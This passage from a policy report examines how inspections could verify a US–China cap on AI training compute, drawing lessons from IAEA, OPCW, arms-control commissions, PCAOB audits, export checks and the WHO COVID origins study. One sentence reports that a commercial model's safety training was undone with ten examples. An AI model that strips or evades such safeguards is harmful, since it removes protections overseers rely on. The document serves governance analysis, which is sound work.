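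A milder rule would be more realistic for a first agreement between the United States and China. A party that wanted to leave would give 12 months' notice with its reasons, accept inspection during that period, and give inspectors a final count of its chips and their locations. It would keep the chips. The other government would know roughly how large a race to expect and would have a year to prepare or negotiate, though the rule would not prevent a race.

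### Closing the body down

When an inspection body ends, the material it holds can still be harmful or useful. Iran shows the risk of losing such material. In February 2021 it stopped giving the IAEA the recordings from cameras that watched its centrifuge workshops, and kept them itself. In June 2022 it removed the cameras. The IAEA later said that it could not reconstruct how many centrifuges Iran had made in the meantime, so a new agreement would have had to start from an estimate of that number.

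An AI agreement should state that its secrecy rules survive its end and name somebody who can still decide what to release. New START let each side publish overall totals but kept the coordinates and diagrams of sites secret unless a joint commission agreed to release them, and such a commission normally disappears with the treaty. Each government could keep the final reports. The raw job logs and power records should be returned to the host or jointly destroyed, except for one encrypted copy that a neutral country would store for ten years and that only both governments together could open. Without that copy, neither side could later disprove a false story about what inspectors had found.

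*Seals and meters.* The parties should leave the seals on server racks and storage rooms, even after the host gains the right to break them. Leaving a seal in place takes no effort, and if inspections resume two years later, an unbroken seal will show that nobody has opened the rack or room since. Meters hold records and one side built them, so the two sides should read them together one last time, then either destroy them or return them to the builder after the host has examined them.

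Inspectors will look for other jobs long before the body's term ends, particularly when AI companies pay several times as much. If 5% of the remaining staff leave each month, a body of 100 will have 54 left after a year, so it would be weakest in its final year, when cheating is most tempting. Contracts that run six months past the end of the term, with a bonus for staying, would slow these departures. They would also give governments time to change their minds about closing the body, which matters because both UN panels took many months to replace.

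Former inspectors also need legal protection. While the agreement is in force, the host promises not to arrest inspectors for seeing its secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention extends inspectors' immunity for official acts beyond the visit. An AI agreement should extend it beyond the life of the treaty. Otherwise, an engineer who had inspected a laboratory in Hangzhou or San Francisco in good faith could face a spying charge when visiting later.

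## What the body may do with its findings

The agreement should settle in advance whom inspectors must tell when they discover a training run above the cap, and what happens next. The body's powers could range from only recording the finding to ordering the company to delete the model. Stronger powers make a finding matter more, but they also give a government more reason to dispute it or to keep inspectors away from the evidence.

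| Power | What it adds to the body's credibility | What it costs in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Record facts | Both sides argue from the same numbers | Very little, if the host may check the record |
| Report privately to the parties | The host can correct a mistake before it becomes a scandal | Other states may suspect the parties of hiding a breach |
| Publish | Outsiders can check the reasoning for themselves | Companies fear for their secrets, and an innocent host may still lose face |
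| State that a party is in breach | A neutral verdict is harder to dismiss than a rival's | The accused party will call the body biased |
| Refer the case to a higher authority | A breach can have consequences | The outcome depends on who has a vote or a veto there |
| Order a remedy | The body can end a breach itself | Governments may refuse to join a body that can give them orders |

IAEA inspectors establish the facts, and the Director General reports them to the Board of Governors, where 35 governments decide whether a state has broken its agreement and whether to refer the case to the Security Council. Inspectors take no part in that decision, but it can still affect their work. On 12 June 2025 the Board declared Iran in breach, by 19 votes to three with 11 abstentions. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day. Israel had prepared the attack long before, but Iranian officials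 accused the agency of providing a pretext, and within three weeks Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

At the OPCW, the staff team that investigates chemical attacks in Syria names the attackers itself. Some states still argue that the team falls outside the Convention, according to The Trench's *OPCW*. Its first report, in April 2020, blamed the Assad government for two sarin attacks on Ltamenah. Al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) noted the obvious conclusion that Syria had either hidden some of its sarin or made more. OPCW members demanded a full declaration from Syria, did not get one, and suspended its voting rights in April 2021. The suspension continued after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Members restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, citing a "significant change in circumstances", according to Euronews' *Global chemical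 weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

The team's remit covers only Syria. In November 2026 Ukraine published its own investigation, which concluded that Russian forces were using riot-control agents on the battlefield, in breach of the Convention. OPCW staff confirmed that Ukraine's methods met their standards. Britain then asked the other members to support "independent OPCW identification of those responsible" in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Without independent identification, the accusation comes from Ukraine and its allies, which makes it easier for Russia to dismiss.

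An agreement between two states does not need referrals or remedies. International law already lets one party to a bilateral treaty suspend it if the other commits a serious breach. If the body established that a Chinese run had exceeded the cap, the United States could lift its own cap the next day. An order from the body would add little, because neither government would obey one it disliked. For an agreement among many states, the draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposes the strongest powers. Its Executive Council could demand extra monitoring, make a state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions, and its staff could pause a training run if the model showed worrying abilities.

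### Consultative commissions

Before anyone declares a breach, the two governments can try to explain the facts to each other. The United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972 to handle questions about their limits on missiles and missile defences. Each sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers. They met at least twice a year, and neither side could publish the proceedings without the other's consent. The commission could decide something only if both sides agreed. The INF Treaty and New START had similar commissions.

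The commission handled minor disputes well. In the 1970s American crews put shelters over missile silos while working on the silos, and Soviet officials complained that the shelters blocked their satellites' view. The United States cut the size of the shelters by almost half in 1977. In 1976 the Soviet side acknowledged that it had missed a deadline for dismantling 41 old launchers, promised to finish by June, and kept that promise.

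Each of these problems was easy to fix, and neither government had to admit bad faith. Privacy helped too, because an unreported concession does a leader no political harm at home. Both sides also wanted the agreement to last.

In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. Soviet officials said it would track satellites. The Americans raised it in the commission without resolving it, then accused Moscow publicly in January 1984. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation in October 1989.

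The two sides disagreed about what was reasonable in the case of the silo shelters, and talking could narrow the gap. But the Soviet government already knew what the Krasnoyarsk radar was for, so it had nothing to learn from more talks, and only a confession or demolition would have satisfied Washington. The commission's private meetings also made some Americans suspicious. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called it an "Orwellian memory-hole" into which complaints about Soviet violations vanished.

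A party can also stay away from meetings. In November 2022 Russia postponed a session of the New START commission in Cairo shortly before it was due to open, and three months later it suspended its participation in the treaty.

An AI agreement would produce many disputes suited to a commission. The two sides might disagree about whether a meter failed by accident, or whether two training runs that share data count as one. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed in September could carry the first warning, and a commission could then work out what had happened. A secret data centre would be more like the Krasnoyarsk radar, and the other side would need its own evidence or the right to inspect the site.

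### Challenge inspections and why nobody asks for them

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any member can demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory. The suspect has no right to refuse. With the details in the Convention's annex, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The accusing state sends its request, with its evidence, to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time.
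2. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and notifies the suspect at least 12 hours before the inspectors land.
3. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention.
4. The inspectors and the host settle the boundary of the site, and the host must let them inside within 108 hours of their arrival.
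5. The Director-General sends the inspectors' report to every member, including their assessment of how well the host cooperated. The Council then considers whether the host broke the rules and whether the accuser abused its right, in which case the accuser may have to bear some of the cost.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of all 41 Council members, or 31, vote to block it. Neither the accuser nor the suspect may vote, so if both sit on the Council, nine of the other 39 members can ensure the inspection goes ahead by declining to block it. The 1996 test-ban treaty instead requires at least 30 of 51 council members to vote for an inspection. The many-state AI draft requires a majority of its council in favour, and the two-power draft by Scher and colleagues requires both powers' consent. A state with few allies can therefore get an inspection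 more easily under the chemical weapons rule than under any of the others.

Yet no state requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the Convention took effect, and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). No request had become public by late November 2026. Some members have neglected to prepare for such an inspection. By May 2025, 51 had not told the OPCW where inspectors should enter their country, and 107 had given it no information on radio frequencies that inspectors could use.

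Governments have several reasons not to request a challenge inspection. The accuser must disclose what it knows, which may expose a spy or a satellite's abilities. The request also makes an enemy of the suspect and any great power behind it, and the suspect can demand an inspection in return. The worst outcome may be a team that finds nothing, because the suspect can then cite its report against every later accusation. The United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites in April 2018 without first requesting an inspection of any of them. Greengarden (2020) argued in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that they should have requested one.

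Governments also have easier options. They have asked the OPCW for help through specially arranged missions in Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and Britain. They can also send formal questions to a state they suspect, which must answer within 10 days. In October 2021, 45 states used this right to ask Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny (Quinn 2021, *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny*). Russia sent its own questions to Britain, Germany, France and Sweden, then circulated a critique of their answers, which it titled an "assessment" (Russia 2021).

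The same thing nearly happened again this year. On 14 February five European states said that Russia had killed Navalny with epibatidine, a poison derived from a frog. Russia's representative called the claims "absurd insinuations", according to Meduza's *Russia categorically rejects Navalny poisoning allegations in formal note* (2026). The five states sent a formal request for clarification on 5 March and had Russia's reply by 13 March. OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records that France wrote again on 4 May. That was 60 days after the request, the point at which the Convention lets a dissatisfied state ask for a special session of all the members. Russia answered within the deadline, but the two sides seem to have been no closer to agreeing on the facts.

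The possibility of a challenge inspection may deter cheating, though nobody can test this and it did not deter Syria. The yearly quotas of short-notice visits under the INF Treaty and New START seem a better arrangement, because neither side had to give a reason for a visit, so requesting one was not an accusation.

Delay is a further problem for AI inspections. Under the chemical rules, a host gets 12 hours' notice and can keep inspectors out of a site for up to five days in all. Traces of nerve agent can survive that long, but an operator can stop a training run in seconds and carry away the weights on a drive. The many-state AI draft requires access within 24 hours and lets officials search vehicles leaving the site. Inspectors would still depend on meters and logs that were already running before anyone complained.

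### Being right and being believed

UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM after the spying scandal, had to establish whether Iraq still had any banned weapons, a harder job than confirming one suspicion. Its mandate included cameras, sensors and no-notice visits to factories that could make both civilian and military goods, according to *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria*. In November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm, and inspectors under Hans Blix, the former head of the IAEA, arrived later that month. They made more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites before leaving in March 2003.

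Blix's tone changed over several reports to the Council. On 27 January he said that Iraq did not appear to have genuinely accepted disarmament and that it had not accounted for 6,500 chemical bombs containing about 1,000 tonnes of agent. On 14 February he said inspectors had found no banned weapons, only a few empty chemical munitions, and warned against assuming that unaccounted-for items existed. By 7 March Iraq was destroying missiles that exceeded the permitted range, and Blix said the remaining work would take months. The IAEA, which handled nuclear inspections, had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme.

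Before the invasion began on 20 March, governments quoted the parts of the inspectors' reports that suited them. American and British leaders relied on the January report and the missing bombs, while France, Germany and Russia used the later reports to ask for more time. When inspectors visited places suggested by intelligence agencies and found no banned weapons, the US government could take this as proof that Iraq had hidden them well.

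The Iraq Survey Group, a mainly American-led team of over a thousand people, then searched the country. In its final report in 2004, Charles Duelfer, a former deputy chairman of UNSCOM, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted production, though Saddam Hussein hoped to do so once sanctions ended. Iraq had destroyed many weapons in secret and could not prove it. Saddam had also wanted Iran to think he might still have them. American troops later found roughly 5,000 old chemical shells and bombs, mostly from before 1991, so the inspectors had missed some weapons but were right about the main question.

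A little probability helps explain why their findings persuaded so few of the doubters. Suppose a government thinks the chance that a state is hiding weapons is *p*, and believes that inspectors would find them, if they exist, with probability *d*. If the inspectors find nothing, the government should now put the chance of hidden weapons at

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

A government that is 90% sure the weapons exist (*p* = 0.9), and thinks the inspectors would probably miss them (*d* = 0.2), is still 88% sure after a clean report. If it trusts the inspectors to find nine stores in ten (*d* = 0.9), it ends at 47%. A neutral government that starts at 50% with the same trust ends at 9%. The same clean report can therefore leave two reasonable governments with very different beliefs. An inspection body can do little to change *p*, but it can give governments better grounds for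 judging *d* by reporting how much it saw and what it could not see.

The OPCW's reports on the Barzah research centre near Damascus show why the detail in an inspection report matters. Inspectors found no listed chemicals there in two visits in 2017, and the Director-General reported this in March 2018. Three weeks later, American, British and French strikes hit the centre. Greengarden points out that Syria had postponed the first visit, which gave it over five weeks' notice, and that inspectors did not see every area. The reports did not explain why, and were vague about which chemicals the inspectors had tested for. The centre may well have had no role in a chemical weapons programme, but the reports gave a government that doubted this little reason to change its mind.

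People can also read too much into a finding. The OPCW verified by 2014 that Syria's declared chemical stockpile was gone. Its finding covered only what Syria had declared, but Secretary of State John Kerry said the deal had got "100 percent" of the chemical weapons out. Assad went on using chemical weapons, as Koblentz (2026) recalls in *Chemical Security Is National Security*.

An AI body would face both kinds of misreading. If its inspectors confirmed 95% of the chip time at declared sites, a hostile politician could describe the rest as a secret programme, much as Iraq's missing bombs were described as hidden. A careless minister could announce that the other side had stopped racing. The body could make both misreadings harder by giving the same figures with every conclusion: the number of sites visited, the share of chip time confirmed and the number of requests the host refused.

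### Alarms that nobody has to raise

The record of the Chemical Weapons Convention supports Andersson Sundén and colleagues' case for an automatic trigger. With one, governments would not have to accuse anyone, and friends and enemies would be treated alike.

The alarm would also go off by mistake. Suppose 200 data centres each send a weekly record of compute use, or 10,400 records a year. Two of those records show real breaches, and the alarm goes off for both.

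| Share of innocent records that set off the alarm | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 104 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 16% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 66% |

The many-state draft allows 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, so an alarm that wrongly flagged one record in 100 could use up several countries' allowances. Engineers can make the alarm less sensitive, but it will then probably miss some real breaches.

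The two governments would also argue over the alarm settings. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%. If alarms rise in line with compute, American companies will set off about five for every Chinese one. Washington might then ask for a limit set as a share of each country's total, so that a Chinese company would trip the alarm with a run one fifth the size of an American one. Keeping the settings secret would make it harder for developers to stay just below them, but a government that does not know the settings cannot tell whether they are fair. Before signing, negotiators could test proposed settings on a year of old records from both countries. They could also keep some random visits to catch developers who have learned to avoid the alarm.

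The EU's AI Act suggests a gentler way to use an alarm. Gomes explains that the Act presumes a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has high-impact capabilities, but lets its developer try to rebut the presumption. An alarm could likewise require a company to explain itself, with records, within five days. If good explanations resolved nine in ten false alarms, even the worst setting in the table would lead to only about ten needless visits a year. If governments judged the explanations, they would again be making accusations. The agreement could instead have inspectors judge them, and let a visit go ahead unless both governments cancelled it.

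An alarm cannot show whether a model is dangerous. Gomes cites 2024 experiments in which researchers undid a commercial model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20, and no compute meter would register so little training.

The chemical weapons negotiators had a similar difficulty, because chemists keep inventing new poisons and any list of banned ones would soon be out of date. They instead banned toxic chemicals by purpose, and the test is whether the types and quantities fit a peaceful use, according to the Arms Control Association's *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban*. A country may keep a few grams of sarin for testing gas masks, but not a tanker full. AI inspectors could apply a weaker version of this test. If a company declared a small model for weather forecasting and used 10²⁵ FLOP on it, the inspectors could report that the compute did not fit the declaration,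 without claiming to know what the model could do. They should leave verdicts on dangerous capability to a separate panel of experts from both countries, which publishes its reasons and any dissent. Honest experts can disagree about such verdicts, and a verdict against one party would damage the inspection body's reputation for counting accurately.

Even a perfect alarm only starts an inspection, and a government that cannot stop the inspection will try to discredit the result, sometimes before there is one. In 2017 Russia and Iran proposed their own inquiry into the sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, and the OPCW's Executive Council voted the proposal down. Western diplomats told The Century Foundation that the two countries might have wanted to use the defeat to undermine later inspections.

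### Whether to publish

A body of two states has good reason to keep disputes private at first, but complete secrecy would not last. Privacy would make companies readier to hand over records and let an innocent party clear up a mistake without publicity. However, American law requires the State Department to report every year on how well other countries keep their arms control agreements, and much of that report is public. American accusations would therefore tend to become public, while China could choose whether to release its own. Complete secrecy would also leave other countries, which would live with the results of a race, knowing only that the two powers had met and said they were satisfied.

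The body could publish yearly totals, such as visits made and the share of chip time confirmed, without naming any site. A dispute could stay private for a fixed time, after which either government might release the body's conclusion with the host's reply attached. The Convention's 60 days would be too long, because a forbidden 116-day run caught on its fiftieth day would be almost finished before anyone outside heard of it. The draft multilateral AI agreement gives the accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain, so a two-week limit would leave the commission some time to work.

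The released conclusion should be short, since each side in 2003 found something useful in Blix's long and careful reports on Iraq. Inspectors could choose from three fixed phrases: the evidence is consistent with the agreement, the evidence is inconsistent with it, or the inspectors are unable to conclude. Saying they are unable to conclude need not embarrass them. ABACC's inspectors said so and, as a result, got the information they were missing within a week.

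## What the United States and China have let each other inspect

The United States and China have a shorter record of inspections than the examples described so far, most of which grew out of the Cold War or treaties with many members. American regulators inspect the Chinese accounting firms that audit companies listed in New York, and American export officials visit Chinese buyers to check how they use American goods. In early 2021, a team convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) spent four weeks with Chinese scientists studying how COVID-19 began. All of this took place in China, and none of it gave Chinese officials a right to inspect anything in the United States.

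| | Audits | Exported goods | Origins of COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who looked | Staff of an American regulator | American export officers | 17 foreign and 17 Chinese experts |
| What they saw | Accounting firms' papers and staff | Buyers' premises and the goods | Chinese researchers' results, and places in Wuhan |
| How long | No end date, but a yearly reassessment | One visit at a time | 28 days |
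| Penalty for refusing | Chinese companies lose their American listings | Chinese buyers lose American supplies | None |
| Whether both sides accepted the result | Yes in 2022, with American doubts since | Mostly, case by case | No |

### Audit papers

An accounting firm that audits a company keeps working papers, such as bank confirmations, copies of contracts and notes, to show how it checked the accounts. Since the Enron scandal, an American regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), has inspected these papers at firms that audit companies traded in the United States. The PCAOB works in more than 50 jurisdictions, but Chinese authorities obstructed it in mainland China and Hong Kong for more than a decade, according to its *Fact Sheet* (2022). According to *The Accountant*, Chinese law requires companies to keep records of transactions in China inside the country,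 and state-secrets laws limit what foreigners may see.

In 2020 the Chinese chain Luckin Coffee admitted that staff had invented about $300 million of sales. That December, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required the audit board to decide each year whether a foreign government was blocking its inspections. If inspections were blocked three years in a row, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would have to ban trading in the shares of companies whose auditors the board could not inspect. The board found obstruction in 2021, so bans could have begun in 2024. About 260 Chinese companies, worth some $775 billion, were listed in the United States in late 2022.

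Chinese regulators conceded before any ban was due. In April 2022 they proposed dropping a rule that Chinese officials must lead on-site inspections by foreign regulators. In August they signed a protocol with the audit board, under which the board alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect. Its inspectors could see complete working papers, keep what they needed and question anyone who had worked on an audit. Two further agreements covered the conduct of inspections and investigations, according to the SEC's *Statement of Protocol*. China's securities regulator described the deal differently, saying that the Americans would obtain the papers through Chinese regulators, who would also take part in the interviews.

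More than 30 of the board's staff then worked in Hong Kong from September to November, taking testimony and reviewing documents, CFO Dive reported. They inspected KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PwC in Hong Kong. On 15 December the board announced that it had secured complete access for the first time and withdrew its earlier findings of obstruction (PCAOB, 2022). Chinese regulators welcomed the decision.

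The inspectors had reviewed eight audits and found serious deficiencies in seven, where the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The companies' accounts might still have been correct. Vedder's *PCAOB Issues New HFCA Act Determination Report* noted that the board would publish the deficiencies and refer them for investigation and possible sanctions. In November 2023 two PwC firms, one in Hong Kong and one on the mainland, agreed to pay a total of $7 million in a separate case about staff sharing answers to training tests.

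Congress shortened the trigger from three blocked years to two at the end of 2022, but American confidence in the arrangement has since slipped. *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) reported that SEC chair Paul Atkins told a Senate committee in February that the board's new members would look into suspicions that China may be gaming the deal. He asked how anyone could tell whether the auditors' access was robust. This remains a suspicion, but inspectors who examine mainland audits from Hong Kong depend on the firms to bring everything. National Law Review's *PCAOB Confirms Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Auditing Firms* warned when access was confirmed that visits to the mainland would remain important.

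### Exported goods

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of sensitive goods. After a shipment, its officers may visit the buyer to confirm that the company exists and that the goods are where they should be. In 2004 the American and Chinese commerce ministries reached an understanding on how to conduct these end-use checks in China. American officers ask the Chinese ministry to arrange each visit, and its officials normally come along.

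The ministry could therefore prevent a check by failing to schedule it, without refusing it. Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping Semiconductor Export Controls on China* (2022) reported persistent Chinese refusals to schedule checks in time. A dishonest buyer can use the delay to bring diverted goods back or prepare an explanation.

In October 2022 the Bureau attached a penalty to delay, in two steps that Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* set out:

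1. If a host government's lack of cooperation holds up a check for 60 days after the request, the Bureau puts the buyer on its Unverified List. Exporters can then no longer use licence exceptions for that buyer, and must obtain a signed statement from it before shipping anything else.
2. If another 60 days pass without a check, officials begin the process of moving the buyer to the Entity List, which cuts it off from most American technology.

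The Bureau added 31 Chinese parties to the Unverified List on the same day, including the memory-chip maker YMTC. Two months later Alan Estevez, then head of the Bureau, said that the United States was "seeing better behavior", but he would not say whether officers had been able to complete a check on YMTC (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Seeing ‘Better' End-Use Checks in China*, 2022). That month the Bureau removed 27 entities from the list after verifying them (law firm note, *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High-Tech Chinese Companies to Entity List*). It removed another 33 in August 2023, 27 of them Chinese, and four more that December, one of which belonged to the Chinese government. The Bureau credited the new policy with better Chinese cooperation (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Removes 4 Chinese Companies From Unverified List*, 2023).

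These 64 removals in 14 months show that visits took place, but not how thorough they were. The timing strongly suggests that the penalty worked, since Chinese officials had delayed checks for years and stopped doing so within months. But in December 2022 the Commerce Department put YMTC on the Entity List anyway, on the ground that it might supply companies already under sanctions. Governments and companies have less reason to cooperate with a check if they expect to be penalized whatever the inspectors find.

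Neither government has announced an arrangement of this kind for AI chips, and the existing procedure would work poorly for them. An officer could confirm that a server rack was where the buyer said, but not what it had been computing. The two waiting periods total 120 days, so the 116-day training run in the earlier example would finish before they ended. A visit to a Chinese buyer would also reveal nothing about chips that a Chinese company rents in a third country.

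### The origins of COVID-19

WHO member states asked the organisation in May 2020 to find the source of the COVID-19 virus. The WHO could not enter China without permission, so it negotiated terms of reference, dated 31 July 2020, with the Chinese government. Under these terms, the two sides would not exclude any hypothesis. But the listed studies dealt with hospital records, deaths, stored blood, sewage, and the animals and goods sold at the Huanan market in Wuhan, where many early patients had worked or shopped. WHO (2020) lists no study of any laboratory. Both sides also had to agree on the team's members.

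The WHO sent China a list of ten foreign experts on 30 September, and China replied on 15 October that it had no objection. These ten and seven people from the WHO and the World Organisation for Animal Health joined 17 Chinese experts under two heads, one from each side. Members undertook to keep information confidential and served in a personal capacity. They reached all conclusions jointly, so in effect the Chinese half could block any finding.

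The foreign members spent the first 14 of their 28 days in quarantine, talking to Chinese colleagues by video. For the other 14 they remained under health monitoring, so the two sides had to plan and agree every visit and interview in advance. They made nine visits in seven days, including to hospitals, the closed market and the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses. According to WHO (2021), Chinese researchers had carried out the studies beforehand and presented the results to the foreign experts, who reviewed them and asked for further analysis.

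One of those studies shows why raw data mattered. Chinese health institutions reviewed 76,253 records of respiratory illness from October and November 2019, picked out 92 possible COVID-19 cases, and concluded after testing and further review that none was COVID-19. An outsider who sees only the result has to trust how the institutions chose the 92. If one in 1,000 of the records they set aside was a COVID-19 case, they missed about 76 patients. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member of the team, said afterwards that the foreign experts had asked for individual data on 174 patients who fell ill in December 2019 and had received mainly a summary.

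In March 2021 the joint team reported that the virus had most probably reached people from bats through another animal, and called a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely". The same day, the WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the team had had difficulty getting raw data and that the assessment had not been extensive enough (McGregor 2021, *WHO says its own report on COVID origin is inadequate*). The United States and 13 other governments published a joint statement of concern (UK government, *WHO-convened COVID-19 origins study*), while China's Foreign Ministry (2021) praised the experts' professionalism. In July the WHO proposed a next phase that would include audits of Wuhan laboratories, and China rejected it.

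A new WHO advisory group of 27 experts spent more than three years on the question. Its report, WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), also found that most of the available evidence pointed to animals. Unlike the joint team, though, the group concluded that nobody could rule out or prove the laboratory theory without more information. China had not supplied the health records of laboratory staff or documents on biosafety, although the WHO had asked several times, and it had withheld hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients (WHO, 2025). The group also asked the United States and Germany for information and did not get everything it needed.

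China's health commission said that the 2025 report contained "false information based on subjective speculation" and made groundless demands of China, according to CGTN (2025). The United States left the WHO in January 2026, citing the organisation's handling of the pandemic among its reasons. In a 2026 *Nature* article, 23 of the 27 experts repeated that there could be no certainty until their requests were met (University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID’s origins*).

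The joint team should not have rated the likelihood of a laboratory accident, because its terms of reference included no study of the subject and it had spent one day visiting the institute. The withheld data may not have been incriminating. Genetic data from the market that Chinese scientists released in 2023 strengthened the case that animals susceptible to the virus had been on sale there, as WHO's *SAGO statement on newly released SARS-CoV-2 metagenomics data from China CDC* noted. A government can therefore damage its own defence by withholding data.

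### Mandates, escorts and penalties

Of the three arrangements, the American audit inspections produced the most evidence that both governments accepted. The audit board's inspectors were asked a narrow question, whether particular auditors had done their job, and could see nearly everything relevant. The experts in Wuhan were asked a very broad question and saw only part of the evidence. This suggests that a joint AI body should take on few questions and insist on full records for each.

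The two cases also differed in their stakes. A bad audit report embarrasses an accounting firm, while the Wuhan study might have blamed China for a pandemic with more than seven million reported deaths by 2023. Checking a compute cap would be more like an audit. An inquiry into an AI accident would be more like the Wuhan study, because the host government would fear liability and already know things that the inspectors did not. The two governments should therefore agree on the rules for inquiries before an accident happens. They could require companies to deposit a sealed copy of certain logs with the joint body every day, so that the host could not withhold the raw data later.

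Chinese officials had some part in all three arrangements, but their presence mattered less than who chose what to inspect and when. Under the protocol, the audit board could choose any audit, and a Chinese official in the room could not change what was in the file. An official can do more harm in an interview, because an engineer is unlikely to accuse an employer in front of someone from the government. Inspectors could ask several engineers the same questions separately and compare their answers with the logs. An escort who also arranges the timetable, as in the export checks, can do the most harm.

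The penalties probably had the largest effect. For a decade, China's secrecy laws looked like an absolute bar to audit inspections, until the United States threatened penalties for blocking them. As with spying under cover of inspection, deterrence depends on the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that it will be imposed. American officials could always have threatened Chinese listings, but nobody expected them to act, so that chance was close to zero. The 2020 Act raised it by requiring the SEC to impose the ban after enough years of blocked inspections.

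The United States could do this because Chinese companies wanted its investors and its technology. China has less such leverage over American AI laboratories, though its control of rare-earth supplies would give it some. It would also be unlikely to accept an agreement that let only one side punish a refusal. The obvious penalty for both sides to use is loss of the same access. If one government turned inspectors away from a site, the other could close a site of similar size to inspectors on the same day. This penalty would be weaker than a delisting, particularly against a government that thinks it has little to learn from its rival's laboratories. The agreement might therefore also let the other side suspend its own cap if the refusal lasted more than a week or two.

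### Why audit papers differ from model weights

The audit protocol let American inspectors keep information as needed. No AI company could accept such a clause for model weights, because a rival who copied the weights would have the model. Copying every working paper from an online retailer's audit would reveal a great deal about the retailer, but not enough to reproduce it.

Weights are also much less useful to inspect than financial records. An accountant can read a bank confirmation and see that the figure is wrong, but a trillion weights do not show how much compute was used to produce them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative observes that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. Dong is more hopeful, arguing that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing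 anything about a model's weights or data. Dong is a scholar at a leading Chinese university, so this argument suggests that Beijing might accept such tools more easily than inspectors who read code.

Job records, chip invoices and electricity bills are much closer to audit papers, so negotiators could copy most of the 2022 protocol for them. The joint body would choose the sites and periods to examine without consulting the host, see complete records with only customers' names removed, and question the people who kept them. Inspectors would take away only totals.

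Even then, an AI inspector, unlike the audit board, would be reading records that no outsider had checked. The board's working papers come from an outside accounting firm, which could lose its licence and has compared the company's figures with those of banks and suppliers, whereas an AI company writes its own job records. Six American companies promised under the White House accord to appoint external auditors, who could check those records first, but Chinese companies have made no matching promise.

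### Which agencies could work together

Every arrangement needs an office in each country that can contact its counterpart. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says commentators have usually treated the new AI dialogue as a matter of strategy and trust, and it examines the bureaucracies that would have to run it. No agency in either country inspects AI laboratories for the other's benefit, so the two governments would have to combine the work of several agencies.

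| Task | American agency | Chinese agency |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | Bureau of Industry and Security | Ministry of Commerce and the customs service |
| Data centres and power use | Department of Energy | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the state planning commission |
| Testing models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Cyberspace Administration of China |
| Settling disputes | State Department and Treasury | Foreign Ministry |

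The first pair already deal with each other. BIS's *China Export Control Information* names the Ministry of Commerce and the customs service among the bodies that run China's export controls, and in August 2023 the two commerce ministries began to exchange information on enforcement. But BIS enforces the chip restrictions that Beijing objects to most. If it also supplied the inspectors, Chinese companies would assume that each chip count was a search for smuggled goods. The Department of Energy would be a better choice. It also reviews applications for chip export licences, but it does not enforce the restrictions, and its national laboratories have long experience of verifying nuclear agreements.

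The audit case suggests giving the job to agencies that want the arrangement to survive. China's securities regulator had its own reasons to keep Chinese companies listed in New York, so it had grounds to argue with colleagues who wanted to withhold the audit papers. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology might do the same if inspections brought Chinese companies something they wanted, but the Ministry of State Security would not. The chosen agencies will also need staff, and ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* judged that both governments were still at an early stage of forming positions and recruiting experts.

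### Whether Chinese inspectors could be independent

An inspector in China could not be independent of the state the way an American or European auditor can. Chinese law requires citizens and organisations to assist state intelligence work. The Communist Party supervises ministries, universities and state research institutes. Even private accounting firms with famous foreign names could not show their papers to American inspectors until the government allowed it. The China Focus essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes a research network on AI safety that Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched in 2025. The network could supply expertise, but its members could hardly publish a finding that embarrassed Beijing.

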